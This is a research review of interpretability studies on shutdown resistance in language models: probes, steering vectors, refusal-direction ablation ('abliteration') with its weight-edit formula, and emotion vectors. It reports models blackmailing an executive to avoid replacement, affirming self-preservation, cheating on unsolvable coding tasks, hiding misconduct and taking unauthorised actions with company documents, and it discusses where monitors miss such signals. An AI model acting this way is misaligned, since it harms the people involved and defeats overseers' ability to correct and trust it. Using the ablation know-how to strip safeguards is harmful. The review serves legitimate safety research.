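A researcher should also train a fresh probe on each model to distinguish threats from neutral prompts, which would take more than the project's eight neutral prompts. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old direction gives a low reading, the model still represents the threat, though it may no longer tend to resist. In the study of training against probes, fresh probes detected harmful content about as well after training (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) as before it (0.88 and 0.89), even in models that had become much less harmful.

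The remaining check is to steer the original and trained models towards self-preservation at equal doses and compare what they do. Adding the same multiple of a vector is not necessarily an equal dose, because training can change the size of the activations. One solution comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, who compared directions within a model at a fixed side effect on unrelated text:

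K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is a standard measure of how much the two distributions differ. A researcher could choose each model's steering strength so that K is the same for both, then ask the models to accept shutdown.

The best test would be to try both the old and new directions in both models. If only the new direction brings resistance back in the trained model, and it does so at about the strength that works in the original, the tendency has probably moved rather than disappeared. If neither direction brings it back, removal becomes more likely, but directions extracted from examples can steer poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) covered nine behaviours and 18 models, and its best extracted directions scored 0.17 on average, against 0.68 for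 vectors trained to produce the behaviour.

In the study of training against probes, ablating the refusal direction separated models with similarly low harmfulness scores. It raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with refitted probes by at most 0.07. Those models had learned to avoid harm without refusing. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", chicken fajitas. The result rules out that their low scores depended on the usual refusal direction, but they could still have depended on some other restraint.

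The sprint project did not release its trained adapters, the small sets of added weights that hold what the models learned. It did release its code, prompts and persona descriptions, and the whole pipeline runs in less than an hour on one graphics processor, so others could retrain the models and add these checks with little computing.

### Detecting shutdown without controlling the answer

Davaripour's September 2026 study of Qwen3.5-0.8B kept detection and steering separate. The detector combines many small decision trees and takes 50 numbers from three layers of the model, 32 that summarise the activations and 18 that score concepts such as survival and termination. It recognised 71% of the new scenarios about Qwen's own shutdown and 79% of those about another process.

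The steering direction came from the model's own preference between KEEP, which leaves the process running, and STOP. For 24 training scenarios, Davaripour computed the gradient

g = ∇ₕ(z_KEEP − z_STOP),

where the z terms are the logits of the two answers and h is the activation at the last token of the prompt in one layer. The gradient points in the direction in which a tiny change would favour KEEP fastest. He averaged the gradients over both orders of the answers, which cancels a simple preference for the letter A or B, then over the scenarios, and pushed the model the opposite way.

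Steering changed the model's answer in only two of the new scenarios, and in both the model had already preferred STOP when the answers were listed in the other order. Steering therefore made two inconsistent answers consistent, but did not overturn any KEEP preference that held in both orders. The share of STOP answers rose only from 39.6% to 40.6%. The method was selective, since none of the 192 control cases changed.

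Averaging may explain part of this weakness. If the 24 gradients were equally long and mutually perpendicular, their average direction would give each scenario only 1/√24, or about a fifth, of the push that its own gradient would give. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also lists directions that rotate between contexts as one reason a single vector can fail. Davaripour suggests learning several directions, such as one for Qwen's own shutdown and another for the shutdown of other processes.

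Reusing the detector's information for steering might not have helped, because the features that best identify a topic need not be the ones that drive a choice. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ favours features that vary little within a group, which makes for a good classifier. As λ grows, w approaches the plain difference in means. They compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means than probing did.

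An invented example shows why. Suppose one feature marks the topic of shutdown, another marks the pull towards KEEP, and both average 1 higher in shutdown scenarios than in others. Within each group, the topic feature has a variance of 0.25 and the pull has a variance of 4. With λ at zero, the probe weights the features by 1/0.25 and 1/4, so the topic gets 16 times as much weight. A step of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the pull by only 0.06, whereas the same step along the difference in means changes it by 0.71. If only the pull affects the answer, steering along the probe's direction has much less effect than steering along the difference in means, even though the probe is the better detector.

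This does not explain Davaripour's result, since his vector came from the answer's gradient, not the detector. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often. None had a consistent effect on new questions, so changing the method was not an easy fix there either.

In Davaripour's experiment, the tendency to choose KEEP was clearly present, but steering hardly reduced it. Similarly, if steering a retrained model towards resistance has no effect, the vector may have missed the relevant mechanism.

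## Gemma 3 27B with its refusal direction removed

Researchers can remove something that may be suppressing a model's resistance to shutdown, instead of steering the model towards resistance. Refusal is the obvious candidate because they already know how to switch it off in open models. If a model that normally denies wanting to survive says it does once its refusals stop, post-training may have hidden the tendency without removing it. A paper at a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning workshop reports such a change in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

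### How researchers found the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. They tested 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and chose one using 32 more of each kind. The chosen vector had to stop refusals when ablated and cause them when added, while changing the model as little as possible in other ways.

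On 100 new harmful instructions, the original models refused nearly every time. Ablating the refusal direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The refusal direction could therefore both reduce and induce refusal, whereas the survival vector for Llama 2 produced acceptance of shutdown much more easily than resistance.

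The ablation can also be made permanent by editing the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

where r is the refusal direction scaled to unit length. No part of the model can then write anything along r. Models altered in this way are often called "abliterated", and many are available to download.

An abliterated model can still refuse. After the same edit, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests in a standard test without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

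### Gemma's answers about survival

*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* removed the refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B-it, the chat version of the model. The share of responses that affirmed self-preservation rose from 11.4% to 61.4%. This experiment tests the effects of Gemma's general post-training, not of training aimed at shutdown.

A question about survival asks for nothing harmful, so it is unclear why refusal should matter here. One possible link is shared wording. Arditi and colleagues' automatic scoring counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" as signs of refusal, and a model may use the same phrases to deny that it wants to survive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which also studied Gemma 3 27B, proposes that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse.

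Suppressing the model's assistant identity produced a similar shift in its answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this identity as a direction linked to the default character that a chat model plays. Users can push a model away from the assistant end with deliberate prompts, and some ordinary conversations do so gradually. If the assistant identity holds back statements about survival, those statements could return in a long conversation without anyone altering the activations. But a model that stops playing the assistant may start playing another character, such as a human or a fictional robot, and would then affirm a wish to survive because that character has one.

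According to the Gemma study, suppressing the assistant identity works by a mechanism orthogonal to refusal. If two directions are perpendicular, deleting one leaves the other in place, so the two results come from different interventions. But even two random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the angle alone doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate. A researcher could ablate both directions at once and see whether the affirmations rise further than when either is ablated alone.

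### The case for a hidden tendency

The argument for suppression is that Gemma learned from human text to talk, and perhaps act, as though it wanted to continue existing, and that post-training then taught it to deny this. On this account, the denial depends on the refusal direction, so deleting that direction brings the tendency back. Post-training would then have blocked the tendency's expression without removing it, as Migliarini and colleagues suspect when they distrust models' denials.

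For this to be right, Gemma must have had the tendency before post-training, and post-training must have connected the denials to refusal. The ablation must also remove that restraint without changing much else, and the answers must reflect something that affects the model's behavior.

To check whether the tendency existed before post-training, researchers would have to put the same questions to the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its answers would be hard to interpret. In the introspection study, researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma's activations in some trials and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base model answered yes in 42.3% of trials without an injection, and about as often in trials with one. If it also answered yes when asked whether it wants to survive, it might just be inclined to answer yes.

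The best evidence that post-training connects such denials to refusal comes from *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). They compared Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. The angle between its safety direction and a direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110°. They found no significant change for physical properties of the same things, such as durability. This suggests that tuning links claims about minds to harm, but the change is small, the two directions were already slightly opposed before tuning, and attributing a mind to something is not the same as wanting to survive.

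The assumption that ablation does little except lift a restraint has the most evidence against it. If it were true, ablating refusal should make the chat model more like the base model, but this did not happen in the injection experiment.

| Gemma 3 27B | Says yes when a concept was injected | Says yes when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
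| Chat model with refusal ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The ablated model can distinguish the two kinds of trial, but the base model cannot. The researchers attribute this ability to preference training because in Olmo, another model family, it was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared during preference training. Refusal had therefore been hiding an ability that post-training created. Gemma's affirmations of self-preservation could also come from post-training rather than being left over from pre-training. Such a tendency would be just as hidden, but a developer would have to look for its cause in the post-training data.

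### Whether the ablation creates the answers

The main objection is that a model with weakened refusal may agree with almost anything. In that case, the intervention would have produced the affirmations, and Gemma would have had no suppressed wish to survive.

A researcher could check this by asking both versions of the model whether they agree with "I would be content to be switched off". If we treat the two percentages as the probability of saying yes to a single question, the ablation raised the logit for yes by about 2.5. Suppose the original model says yes to the new statement 80% of the time. If the ablation adds 2.5 to the logit for yes on every question, this rises to 98%. If it uncovers a wish to survive, the logit should fall by the same amount, which lowers the figure to about 24%.

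The injection experiment counts against the strongest version of the objection, that ablation made Gemma agree with everything, since the ablated model said yes in only 7.3% of the trials without an injection. But the injection question has a correct answer, which gives the model less freedom to agree than a question about its wishes does. Ablation raised affirmative answers by similar amounts on two subjects that have little in common, 50 percentage points on the survival questions and 53 in the injection trials. This suggests a third explanation, that ablation may have removed a general habit of denying inner states. That change would be narrower than agreeing with everything, but it would not be evidence of a survival drive.

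Kim and colleagues' results fit a broad shift in answers better than a narrow one. They ablated refusal in Llama 3 8B and two small Gemma 2 models, then asked the models to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 2.17 to 4.77 for the model itself, from 1.88 to 3.66 for technology and from 4.04 to 5.59 for animals. Belief in God and the supernatural also rose. The rating for humans did not change significantly (7.00 to 7.57). Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training selectively suppresses the attribution of minds to non-humans.

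However, the ratings for humans also had the least room to rise. As a share of the distance to the top of the scale, ratings rose by 19% for humans, 22% to 27% for animals, chatbots, technology and natural objects, and 33% for the model itself. This looks more like a general rise with a somewhat larger effect on the model's view of itself. The researchers also steered the models with a "consciousness vector", a direction that makes them agree that they are conscious. The models then rated technology at 6.82, almost as high as humans at 7.11, although people in the researchers' survey rated technology at only 1.86.

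Kim and colleagues' other measures don't rule out the possibility that ablation gave the models a general tendency to agree. Ablation did not change scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so it had not simply damaged the models. But a tendency to agree would not affect those scores either, because the model has to choose between four answers. Across 95 questions from a survey of Americans, ablation also moved the models' answers closer to people's. In the three examples that Kim and colleagues highlight, though, people lean towards yes or the positive end of the scale, so a general shift in that direction would also have brought the models' answers closer to theirs.

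Prompt wording alone can change self-reports almost as much as ablation did. In the Gemma study's tests of frontier models, adding a "presence instruction" to the prompt raised the share of answers affirming subjective experience from 0.8% to 43.2%.

Four controls would help to decide between a suppressed tendency and an effect of the ablation:

| Control | Expected if the ablation uncovers self-preservation | Expected if it creates the answers |
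|---|---|---|
| Matched statements unrelated to survival, which the original model affirms equally rarely | Little change | A similar rise |
| Reversed wording, such as being content with shutdown | Agreement falls | Agreement rises |
| Ablation of random directions along which the activations are equally large | Little change | A similar rise, if general disruption is the cause |
| Decisions about a shutdown, in place of statements about it | More resistance | Little change, or equal changes in scenarios without a shutdown |

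The matched statements should include some about the model's inner life, such as having a favourite colour, and some about the outside world. If the model agrees more with the statements about its inner life but not with those about the outside world, the ablation has probably removed a habit of denying inner states. The random directions would catch a failure like the one *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* found in Gemma 3 12B. An ablation that seemed to stop blackmail had only broken the model, and ablating most random directions also broke it.

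### A vector from Zen koans

The Gemma study includes one experiment on actions, which placed the model in a scenario where an agent facing shutdown and replacement can resort to blackmail. Steering the model with a vector derived from responses to koans, the paradoxical questions and short stories used in Zen Buddhist teaching, reduced blackmail by 46 percentage points and the model's MMLU score by 2.4 points.

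The study found that the koan direction is separate from the representation of self-preservation through which its other interventions worked. It concludes that the vector reduced blackmail without acting through self-preservation or refusal. If so, Gemma's statements about survival may be a poor guide to whether it will blackmail anyone. But self-preservation could still contribute to the blackmail. In the additive model used earlier, a new term of −4 lowers the logit for resisting whether the original push comes from self-preservation, an unfinished task or both. The koan vector may likewise add a new restraint, in which case it suppresses the tendency to blackmail.

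A loss of 2.4 points on MMLU is small, but choosing an answer on MMLU is much easier than reading a set of emails, forming a plan and carrying it out. Steering could therefore damage the agent's ability to plan and act while barely affecting its MMLU score. To rule this out, a researcher would check that the steered agent still handles its ordinary emails properly and that steering with a random vector of equal size leaves the blackmail rate roughly unchanged.

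The more direct test of a hidden tendency would be to run the blackmail scenario on Gemma with its refusal direction ablated. A rise in blackmail would not be enough to show one, because refusal may also prevent blackmail unrelated to survival. The researcher would need a second scenario in which the agent could use the same secret for another purpose, such as getting a customer a discount. If ablation increased blackmail equally in both, it would have removed a general restraint on harmful acts. A larger increase when the agent faced replacement would be much better evidence of suppressed self-preservation.

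### Agents that misbehave less without refusal

Removing refusal can also make agents behave better by some measures. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave agents internal company documents to summarise and log. Half of its 128 scenarios contain evidence of wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicines. Each model ran every scenario five times. A run counted as misaligned if the agent exported, deleted or altered documents, or emailed an outsider such as a regulator or journalist.

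The researchers compared four open models with versions that had lost most of their refusals. These are the results for the scenarios with wrongdoing:

| Model | Any misaligned action, before / after | Contact with outsiders, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.8% / 30.9% | 43.4% / 6.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84.1% / 65.3% | 27.5% / 0.3% |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 52.5% / 64.1% | 7.2% / 5.0% |
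| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.6% / 86.3% | 17.5% / 18.4% |

Gemma's misalignment rate over all scenarios fell from 43.4% to 28.6% after its refusal direction was removed. If refusal only restrained bad behaviour, removing it should have raised this rate or left it unchanged. The results for Llama and Qwen are consistent with that explanation in the scenarios with wrongdoing, but those for Gemma and Mistral are not. An altered model therefore differs from the original in more than its lack of restraints.

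Much of the improvement in Gemma and Mistral comes from a fall in whistleblowing, which many people would not call misconduct. Keluskar and colleagues attribute such reports to safety training, which leads models to protect public welfare even when their instructions cover only internal logging. Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it may also encode information the model uses to detect harm. Removing it could then make an agent worse at detecting harm and so less likely to report it, which may explain the fall. In a shutdown test, the same loss could increase resistance by making the agent more likely to use blackmail, or reduce it by making the agent less likely to object to a shutdown it would otherwise have treated as wrong.

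The benchmark is a limited comparison for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma because none of its scenarios threatens the agent with shutdown and it tests a smaller Gemma. The altered Gemma and Qwen are labelled as abliterated, but the altered Llama and Mistral come from the Dolphin series of uncensored models and may differ from the originals in more than refusal.

### Refusal that one direction does not control

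Ablating the refusal direction also leaves some kinds of refusal in place. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals unrelated to safety in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. To produce the second kind, they told a model to decline everything and then asked it harmless questions, such as questions about nuclear fission and fusion.

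They wanted to know how many directions a researcher needs to control each kind of refusal. Their criterion is that control should improve as directions are added, up to some number t, and then level off. It has to hold both for causing refusals by adding directions and for stopping them by ablation, and answers count as successes only if they remain coherent. To ablate k directions at once, they remove everything in the activations that lies in the subspace the directions span:

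h′ = h − Ph,

where P projects onto that subspace. With one direction, this is ordinary ablation. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of examples, by three different methods, and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, as in the 2024 result, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough to control general refusal. Ablating them had little effect on refusals of any kind in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but made many answers incoherent. Ablating the subspace for harmful requests also did little to stop general refusals.

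Both models were small, and neither experiment involved questions about survival. But the finding makes it less likely that ablation made Gemma accept everything, because Gemma could probably still decline for other reasons. It also limits what a negative result could show, because if a retrained model still denied any wish to survive after the ablation, the denial might depend on the kind of refusal that the ablation doesn't remove.

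In models that reason in writing before they answer, earlier reasoning can also restore refusal after a researcher has ablated it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that steering one reasoning model against refusal succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning and in 94% when the model could write new reasoning under the steering. A researcher who ablates refusal in a reasoning model should therefore let it write new reasoning before asking about shutdown.

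## Reading and steering the decision to blackmail

The experiments on Llama and Gemma mostly measured a model's statements about shutdown. Two studies from 2026 instead looked inside a model as it decided whether to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Anthropic studied an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a single researcher studied Gemma 3 12B. Both report that steering a model towards calm lowered its blackmail rate. In Gemma, however, steering along the direction that predicted the decision hardly changed that decision.

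### Emotion vectors in an early Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes vectors for 171 emotion concepts, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories through the model, recorded its activations and used them to derive a vector for each emotion.

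To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers used prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user had taken some Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model answered, and the "calm" vector became less active.

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its reasoning, and spiked where the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. The vector therefore tracks whichever character's desperation matters at that point, so an alarm based on it could also go off when a model merely reads a desperate email.

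Without steering, the early version blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced especially extreme responses, including one in which the model wrote that it had to choose between blackmail and death. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results, because it would not normally raise the rate with one vector and lower it with another.

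Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A lower blackmail rate can therefore hide worse conduct. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so nervousness seems to act as a restraint in this model.

The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails, so comparing it with the early version is useful for studying removal. If "desperate" still spiked in the released model at the point where the early one chose blackmail, later training would have left that reaction in place and changed what it leads to. If the spike were gone, training would have changed how the model reacts to the threat itself.

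### Desperation or a lack of options

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the "desperate" vector may represent a situation instead of an emotion. People use the language of desperation to describe someone who is running out of options, so a vector derived from stories about desperate characters would partly match the model's representation of that situation. Steering with the vector would then work only to the extent that it overlaps with that representation.

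On programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" each increased cheating by a similar amount. Subtracting "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters, but with "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning remained composed. Peiris thinks that if desperation were driving the cheating, the text should have looked desperate. This objection is weak because an internal state can affect a decision without affecting the writing style. Anthropic takes the result as a warning that such a state can shape behaviour without leaving any trace in the text.

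Results from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, give the objection more support. Peiris reports from its system card that steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions in agentic tasks, while steering with vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Anthropic's explanation is that negative emotions make the model stop and think. But a vector for perfectionism, which is a personality trait and not an emotion, also reduced destructive actions. Both kinds of vector may have made the model more likely to treat the situation as one that calls for care. Whatever the explanation, developers can't assume that making a model feel better, or act as if it did, will make it safer.

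The disagreement matters most for what a monitor can detect. Anthropic also found a feature in Mythos Preview for unsafe and risky code, and the closest emotion vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it. Since 0.13² is about 0.017, each of those vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Several emotion vectors together could account for more, but a monitor using only one would miss most of this signal.

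Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its own misconduct. Anthropic's system card reports other features for those episodes, such as one for avoiding suspicion, but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, monitoring for desperation would miss this kind of concealment. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the vectors change what Claude writes, but finds no sign of the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals.

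Under either interpretation, the "desperate" vector tracks something more general than self-preservation. Its activation also rises when Claude repeatedly fails a programming test or runs short of tokens in a long coding session. A probe trained to separate threats to the model's existence from other threats could miss this signal, because desperation can be high under both kinds of threat.

This generality also affects what training removes. Suppose that the logit for misconduct is 4·d − 3, where d is the model's level of desperation, and that a threat of replacement and an impossible task each set d to 1. The model then misbehaves 73% of the time in either situation. If training teaches it to stay calm about replacement, d falls to 0 there and the rate drops to 4.7%. But desperation still leads to misconduct, so the model still misbehaves 73% of the time on impossible tasks. It might also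 resist a shutdown order that arrived during one. A developer who tested only threats of replacement would wrongly think that training had removed the problem.

### Training a model to sound calm

Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations intact and teach the model to hide them. It calls this a learned form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. In the case of shutdown, a model might learn to accept its replacement in calm language while the same internal state still made it more likely to resort to blackmail.

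*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) partly tests this worry on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in 35% of its responses at 5 or more out of 10. Post-training seems to have made this worse. When asked to continue a response that had started neutrally, the chat version expressed high frustration in 6% of cases and the base model in 2%.

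Preference training on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. *Gemma Needs Help*, the researchers' online summary of the same name, reports that the model's internal signals of negative emotion also fell at every layer. This counts against concealment, though a lower reading can also mean that training rotated the direction that represents negative emotion.

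A further experiment makes concealment less likely. Training only layers 40 onwards, of 62, did not reduce the frustration, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. If the model had only learned to choose calmer words, training the later layers, which are closer to the output, might have been enough.

The researchers still advise against treating this as a general solution. They don't think Gemma can strategically hide its internal states, but they warn that a more capable model might. The same measurements would be worth repeating on a model trained to talk calmly about its own replacement.

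### How Gemma 3 12B behaves before anyone looks inside

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* ran the blackmail scenario 100 times per condition on seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B had the highest blackmail rate, at 28% of runs. A keyword search of its reasoning found mentions of using the affair as leverage in 95% of runs, so in most runs it considered blackmail and decided against it.

The scenario combines a threat of replacement with a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Gemma blackmailed in 1% of runs with only the threat and in none with only the goal conflict. A model that valued self-preservation for its own sake should have reacted more strongly to the threat alone. The results are more consistent with a model that resists replacement in order to pursue its assigned goal, although they come from one scenario and one model.

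Gemma's blackmail rate rose to 61% when three lines were added to the prompt permitting any strategy, including the use of personal information. The study concludes that the model's default behaviour had hidden the capability. Some of the increase may just be obedience, because the new lines encouraged the model to use what it knew about people. With the same permission, Microsoft's Phi-4 considered leverage more often, in 56% of runs instead of 23%, but blackmailed in only one run out of 100. We would want this kind of result from a retrained model, although a prompt can test only the restraints that permission lifts.

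### Predicting Gemma's choice from its activations

In July 2026, the same researcher examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B. Because the model sampled its words at random, the same prompt led to blackmail in about two-thirds of runs and not in the rest. This comparison is cleaner than most probes have, since both outcomes came from the same model and input.

The researcher manually checked 83 runs that contained blackmail, matched them with runs that didn't, and trained a separate probe on each of the model's 48 layers. They also trained control probes on shuffled labels and corrected for testing many layers.

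When the model first noted that it had leverage, no probe could reliably predict its choice. By the end of its reasoning, the best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.74. The decision may therefore form during the reasoning, but the sample of about 180 runs was too small to rule out a weaker signal earlier.

The late signal might partly reflect what the model had already written. By the end of its reasoning, the model has often stated a plan, and a probe could detect that plan without detecting anything hidden. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text would help test this. If the classifier also reached 0.74, the activations would add little for an auditor who can read the reasoning.

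Next, the researcher computed the difference in mean activations between the two groups and steered the model along that direction. If this direction controlled the choice, steering away from blackmail should have sharply reduced the blackmail rate. The rate fell from 67% to between 53% and 60% at the three layers tested, changes too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the test had seemed to work, but a random push of the same size suppressed blackmail just as much.

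Steering hardly changed a tendency that the model clearly had, as in Davaripour's experiment on Qwen, but this time the steering direction predicted the model's choice.

### A zero from a broken model

Deleting the direction from all 48 layers lowered the blackmail rate to 0%, but only because the model could no longer write an email. The researcher read all 15 outputs and found gibberish, with the same few unrelated words repeated until the length limit.

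Deleting random directions also broke the model in three of five cases. This is surprising, because deleting a random direction normally does almost nothing. A few unusually large activations in the smaller Gemma might explain the damage, or there may have been an error in the code. Until someone finds the cause, we can learn little from the experiment about what this direction does.

A prompt can cause the same problem. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, Llama 3 8B never blackmailed, even when the prompt permitted any strategy. But its output under that prompt was incoherent, so its 0% blackmail rate does not mean the same thing as Phi-4's 1%.

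Researchers should therefore report coherence next to every rate, using a test that suits the task. For a question with two possible answers, checking that the model still gives one of them may be enough, but a test of an email agent also has to check that it handles ordinary messages properly.

### Steering Gemma between desperate and calm

The researcher then built another direction from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing the same situation once in a desperate way and once in a calm way. Steering along this direction at layer 16 had a much larger effect.

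| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Towards calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Towards calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Towards desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The most convincing comparison is at strength 2, where steering towards calm stopped the blackmail and left most outputs coherent, while steering in random directions at the same strength made the output incoherent. The 0% blackmail rate under strong steering towards desperation is meaningless, because hardly any of those outputs made sense.

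The researcher did not test random directions at strength 1. The fall to 13% at that strength is the cleanest result in the study because every output remained coherent, but a random push of the same size might also have reduced blackmail. Comparing directions at equal size is also harsh on the random ones, which do more damage per unit. A fairer control would weaken the random directions until the outputs were coherent, then count how often the model still chose blackmail.

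Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. The percentages are consistent with 15, in which case steering towards calm reduced blackmail from 10 runs to 2. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Steering towards desperate increased blackmail only from 10 runs to 12, which is well within chance. Three of the 15 runs steered towards desperate were incoherent, so every coherent run may have involved blackmail. Even so, the evidence that steering towards calm lowers the rate is much stronger than the evidence that steering towards desperate raises it.

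The researcher is about 80% confident that the steering effect is real, but only about 50% confident that emotion explains it. One reason for doubt is that the emotional and decision directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If only their shared part affected blackmail, steering along the decision direction should have had about three-quarters of the effect of equally strong steering along the emotional direction. The researcher may have steered along the decision direction at the wrong layer or strength, or the effect may come from the part that the two directions don't share, which makes up 44% of the emotional direction's squared length (1 − 0.75²).

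A rerun on a larger model found weaker effects. *Gemotions*, which built emotion vectors for Gemma 4 31B, reports blackmail in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted, and 82% with "calm" added. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition, none is large enough to rule out chance. The high unsteered rate also left little room for an increase, and stronger steering might have had a larger effect.

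### Why a direction can be readable but not steerable

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this gap one feature at a time. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe for truth that other researchers had developed. With a sparse autoencoder, they split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked these in two ways. For the probe, they measured how closely each feature's direction dᵢ matched the probe's direction w:

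cᵢ = w · dᵢ.

For the model, they measured how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the difference between the logits for True and False.

Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. The researchers then deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Deleting the shared features changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The model still answered True or False every time.

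Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than deleting the shared ones did. Similarly, if training changed mainly the features that only a shutdown probe uses, the probe's score would fall but the model would behave almost as before.

However, the shared features did not control honesty. In one test, deleting them changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, without making the model more accurate. A researcher who counted only the changed answers might have thought that the deletion had stopped the model from deceiving.

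*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found the same gap when it looked for directions that control which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 when used for steering, and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, scored 0.530. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for probing and steering usually differ.

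Activation patching, in which the researcher replaces the activations from one prompt with those from another, can work where steering fails. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, found that steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, while patching changed the answers. Patching transfers everything the model represents at that point, including parts that the probe missed. For Gemma, a researcher could copy activations from a run that ends in blackmail into one that does not. Because the two runs contain different text, though, the patch would transfer other information along with the decision.

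### Models that recover from steering

Steering can also fail because the model corrects itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering was still on.

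Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered runs. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 runs.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart. When the researchers gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy of Llama, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. An on-topic passage therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement seen after the correction. The correction may provide more useful context, or it may trigger other mechanisms.

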